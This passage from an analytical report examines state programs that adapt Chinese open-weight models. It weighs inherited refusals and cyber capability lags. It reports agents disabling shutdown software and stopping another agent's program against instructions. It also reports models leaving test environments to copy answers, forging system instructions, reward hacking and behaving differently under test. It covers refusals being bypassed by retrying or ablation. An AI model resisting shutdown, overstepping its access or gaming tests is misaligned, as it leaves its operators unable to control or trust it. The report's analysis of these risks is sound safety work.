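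Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. The evidence on Qwen, the model family that Russian developers favour, comes mostly from the small versions described in earlier sections, which answered some harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

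American critics draw harsher conclusions. A commentary in Just Security proposes government standards covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and argues that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The experiments with hidden behaviours showed that this is possible, but suspicious behaviour can also have an innocent cause. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, writes that follow-up research suggests Qwen models probably contacted Alibaba's servers without permission by accident.

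Chinese developers have started to hold back dangerous abilities, which may protect more than refusals do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by November 2026, Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba had launched its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. It links these changes to a draft Chinese ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

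Removing an ability from a model is difficult when it overlaps with useful skills. Colville reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a new model's training data, yet the model scored only a few points below Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. The model's general programming and reasoning skills probably made up for much of the missing data.

### The case that inheritance helps

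A program that starts from an instruct model and does nothing about safety keeps some of the upstream developer's safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, often badly, but rarely removes all of them. A team that trains its own model, or starts from a base model, has to create nearly all of the model's safety behaviour itself and may not do so. A program that neglects safety may therefore end up with a safer model by fine-tuning an existing instruct model than by training its own.

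*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, described earlier, defends removable safeguards because they deter opportunists. Its argument concerns public releases but could also apply inside a government. A ministry may give thousands of clerks and contractors a general assistant adapted from Qwen. Its leaders might remove the refusals for a hacking unit but have no reason to remove them from an office tool. The remaining refusals could then stop some employees from using it for fraud or harassment. Nobody has measured this effect, which would depend on how much refusal behaviour survived the adaptation.

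The upstream model also limits what a derivative can do. T-Tech's adaptation of Qwen3-32B greatly improved its Russian conversation but barely improved its maths. When OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, the model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model, o3. If a well-resourced company gained only that much from its own open model, a program with a few dozen graphics processors is unlikely to make a downloaded model far more capable than the original.

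The argument is strongest for the parts of safety training that a state would want to keep. A commander may resent a model that refuses to discuss weapons, but still wants one that reports accurately, stays within its orders and stops when told to. Here the state's interests largely match everyone else's. Existing methods let developers preserve a parent model's refusals, and similar methods might preserve other behaviours. The Counterfactual suggests that alignment in pretraining may be harder to remove, which would strengthen the argument if correct.

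This works only if the upstream model has these dispositions and the program checks that they survive. T-Tech's paper reports no such check for T-pro 2.0, and a secret military project may be no more careful.

### The case that it helps very little

The main objection is that a military or security service has good reason to remove refusals and can easily do so. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Casper and colleagues add that when many developers modify and redistribute a model in turn, any one of them can more easily introduce harmful behaviour.

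Removing the safety training may not be necessary. UK AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open-weight models on cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a finished program functions, but it complied after a few repeated attempts. The hackers behind LAMEHUG likewise used a Qwen model as Alibaba had released it. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, though it is unclear from this whether they had altered the model.

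Inherited safety training may also be irrelevant to the new use. Companies mostly train models to handle requests from the public, such as questions about fraud or self-harm. If an army used a derivative to rank intelligence reports for a commander, none of the requests would sound harmful, so the model would have no reason to refuse. But it might rank a weak report too highly or sound more certain than the evidence allows. Someone would have to train and test it for that job, because the parent's refusal score doesn't measure how well it would do.

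Further training can add abilities without adding any safety. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed capabilities distilled from American models into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that open release would spread those capabilities beyond any one government's control. Even without distillation, a state program can train a downloaded model to hack or plan operations, as OpenAI did in its own test, and reward only success.

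The limit set by the upstream model also keeps rising. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out seven months later, and Kimi K3 overtook it on cyber tests a month after that. In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on building attacks against web browser flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11. A program that rebuilds its derivative on each new release gains these improvements without doing its own research.

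Some of them make a model more useful as an independent agent. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 kept track of long cyber tasks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. K3 still had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

Inherited refusals will hardly hinder a state that intends to misuse a model, such as by using it for hacking, but they probably do some good in ordinary government work.

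### What open-weight agents have done without permission

Loss of control means a system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Most published tests cover other kinds of harm, but several recent ones address loss of control directly.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that describes itself as an independent safety organisation, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In another long task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere with that agent.

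Fangcun also found improvements over earlier DeepSeek V4 models, including in blackmail scenarios. DeepSeek gave the group no funding or special access, which makes its findings more credible. But the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, and a privately run copy might also behave differently.

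Kimi K3 is another case. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that the American company Frontier Security saw it leave a cyber-testing environment made by the British government. According to Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, the model took the test's answer from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It did not break into anyone else's systems. Frontier Security blamed insufficient cyber controls in the model, but according to Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, someone had also misconfigured the environment so that the model could reach selected websites, including GitHub. K3 cheated by using access it had been given by mistake, which is much less serious than defeating a secure barrier.

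Colville also reviewed the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026:

- Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that used available network access to look for answers outside their tests.
- DeepSeek added that its model reached GitHub by other routes after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Moonshot reported that K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training.
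- Alibaba compared its own Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the test environment for answers, and Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba did not measure how often the attempts worked.

None of these papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident in another organisation's systems. Colville adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either. That is only mildly reassuring, because laboratories choose what to publish, and Chinese rules require them to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

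In the clearest breakout, OpenAI's closed models attacked Hugging Face. Extensive safety work by an upstream developer therefore does not guarantee control of a model, even for that developer.

### Do refusals prevent loss of control?

Refusals and loss of control mostly arise in different situations. A refusal is a response to a harmful request, but an agent may disable its shutdown software while working on a harmless one. The people running DeepSeek's model had not asked for anything it should have refused.

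Colville traces much of this behaviour to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended. A team at Alibaba concluded in June 2026 that continued training towards an imperfect measure of success makes reward hacking inevitable. If so, a derivative can inherit the tendency along with the parent's skill at long tasks, and neither keeping nor removing refusals would address its cause. A state program that trains its agents further on a simple measure, such as the number of computers they break into, could make the tendency worse.

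The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that missing refusals and general malice are partly separate problems, since a model can become deceptive and still refuse harmful requests, or fail to refuse them without showing general malice.

The starting model still matters in some ways. In OpenAI's reinforcement-learning experiments, safety-trained models became less misaligned than helpful-only ones, so safety training may help a model withstand some later training, even if refusals do little. Resistance to hijacking also matters, because an agent that follows planted instructions is outside its operator's control, even if someone else controls it. A military network would be an obvious target for hijacking, and a program built on the 2025 DeepSeek models would have started out seriously vulnerable to it.

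The Fangcun result suggests that obedience to clear instructions matters more than refusal in some situations, since a single instruction to allow shutdown cut shutdown resistance from 39% of tests to 2%. In Halloran's experiments, fine-tuning badly damaged a Llama model's ability to follow instructions, while refusal ablation left it intact. A state program that removes refusals by ablation might therefore keep most of its control over the model, while one that uses crude fine-tuning might lose much of it. This is a guess, because general tests of instruction-following do not measure whether a model accepts shutdown.

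Researchers could run the same shutdown test on a parent model, a copy with its refusals removed and a carelessly fine-tuned copy to see whether the copies behave differently. The Fangcun and Frontier Security tests used models as their developers had released them, so the results do not show what removing refusals would change.

### Could only a frontier developer cause a catastrophe?

Some catastrophic scenarios require an AI that can plan over long periods, evade its operators and defeat the defences of many organisations. These abilities should appear first in the most advanced models. If so, only frontier developers, the companies that build those models, could cause such a catastrophe, and a program built on open weights would be too far behind to do so. This argument depends on how far the program lags behind the frontier.

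| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
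| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made its estimate in May 2026, and the figure for V4 Pro comes from an evaluation CAISI ran in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly.

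Converting a difference in ability into months is imprecise. Epoch AI's four-month lag equals eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. UK AISI's figures cover only cyber abilities, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about others. It also says its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly.

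If catastrophe requires only that an AI reach a fixed level of ability, the lag merely delays the danger. The delay for a state program is roughly:

time after the frontier ≈ lag of open models + time needed to adapt one

With a lag of 4 to 8 months and 3 months for adaptation (an invented figure), a program would reach that level 7 to 11 months after the first frontier developer. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier estimates that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

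The claim is stronger if a catastrophe requires an AI that outmatches everyone else's defences. By the time a trailing program has a given ability, defenders may have had stronger models for months. UK AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is the best support for this version of the claim, though it does not argue that only frontier developers are dangerous.

In mid-2026, open models were also far behind closed ones in the most serious cyber skills. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to attack browser software, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. UK AISI warns that its estimates do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Chinese companies withhold more weights, as Alibaba has done with its flagship, trailing programs could fall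 further behind.

But defenders won't necessarily use the extra time, and a less capable AI can still do great harm if it is given enough authority, such as when a state connects it to weapons or a power grid. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, although that network had no active defenders. The Decoder reports that UK AISI warned against complacency about the gap partly for this reason.

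Low cost could also make up for some lack of ability. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, versus about $85 with comparable closed models. A trailing program could afford many more attempts, and each gives an agent another chance to do something its operators did not intend.

Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a Communist Party newspaper in September 2026 that superintelligence could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Colville summarises his argument that such a disaster will eventually happen if countries put competition ahead of governance and conceal their problems. Zeng is worried about a system far more capable than any current open-weight model, so his warning applies first to frontier developers. His point about concealment applies at least as much to state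 programs. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did. If an agent escaped from a Russian or North Korean military network, the first outsiders to learn of it might be the people whose systems it had entered.
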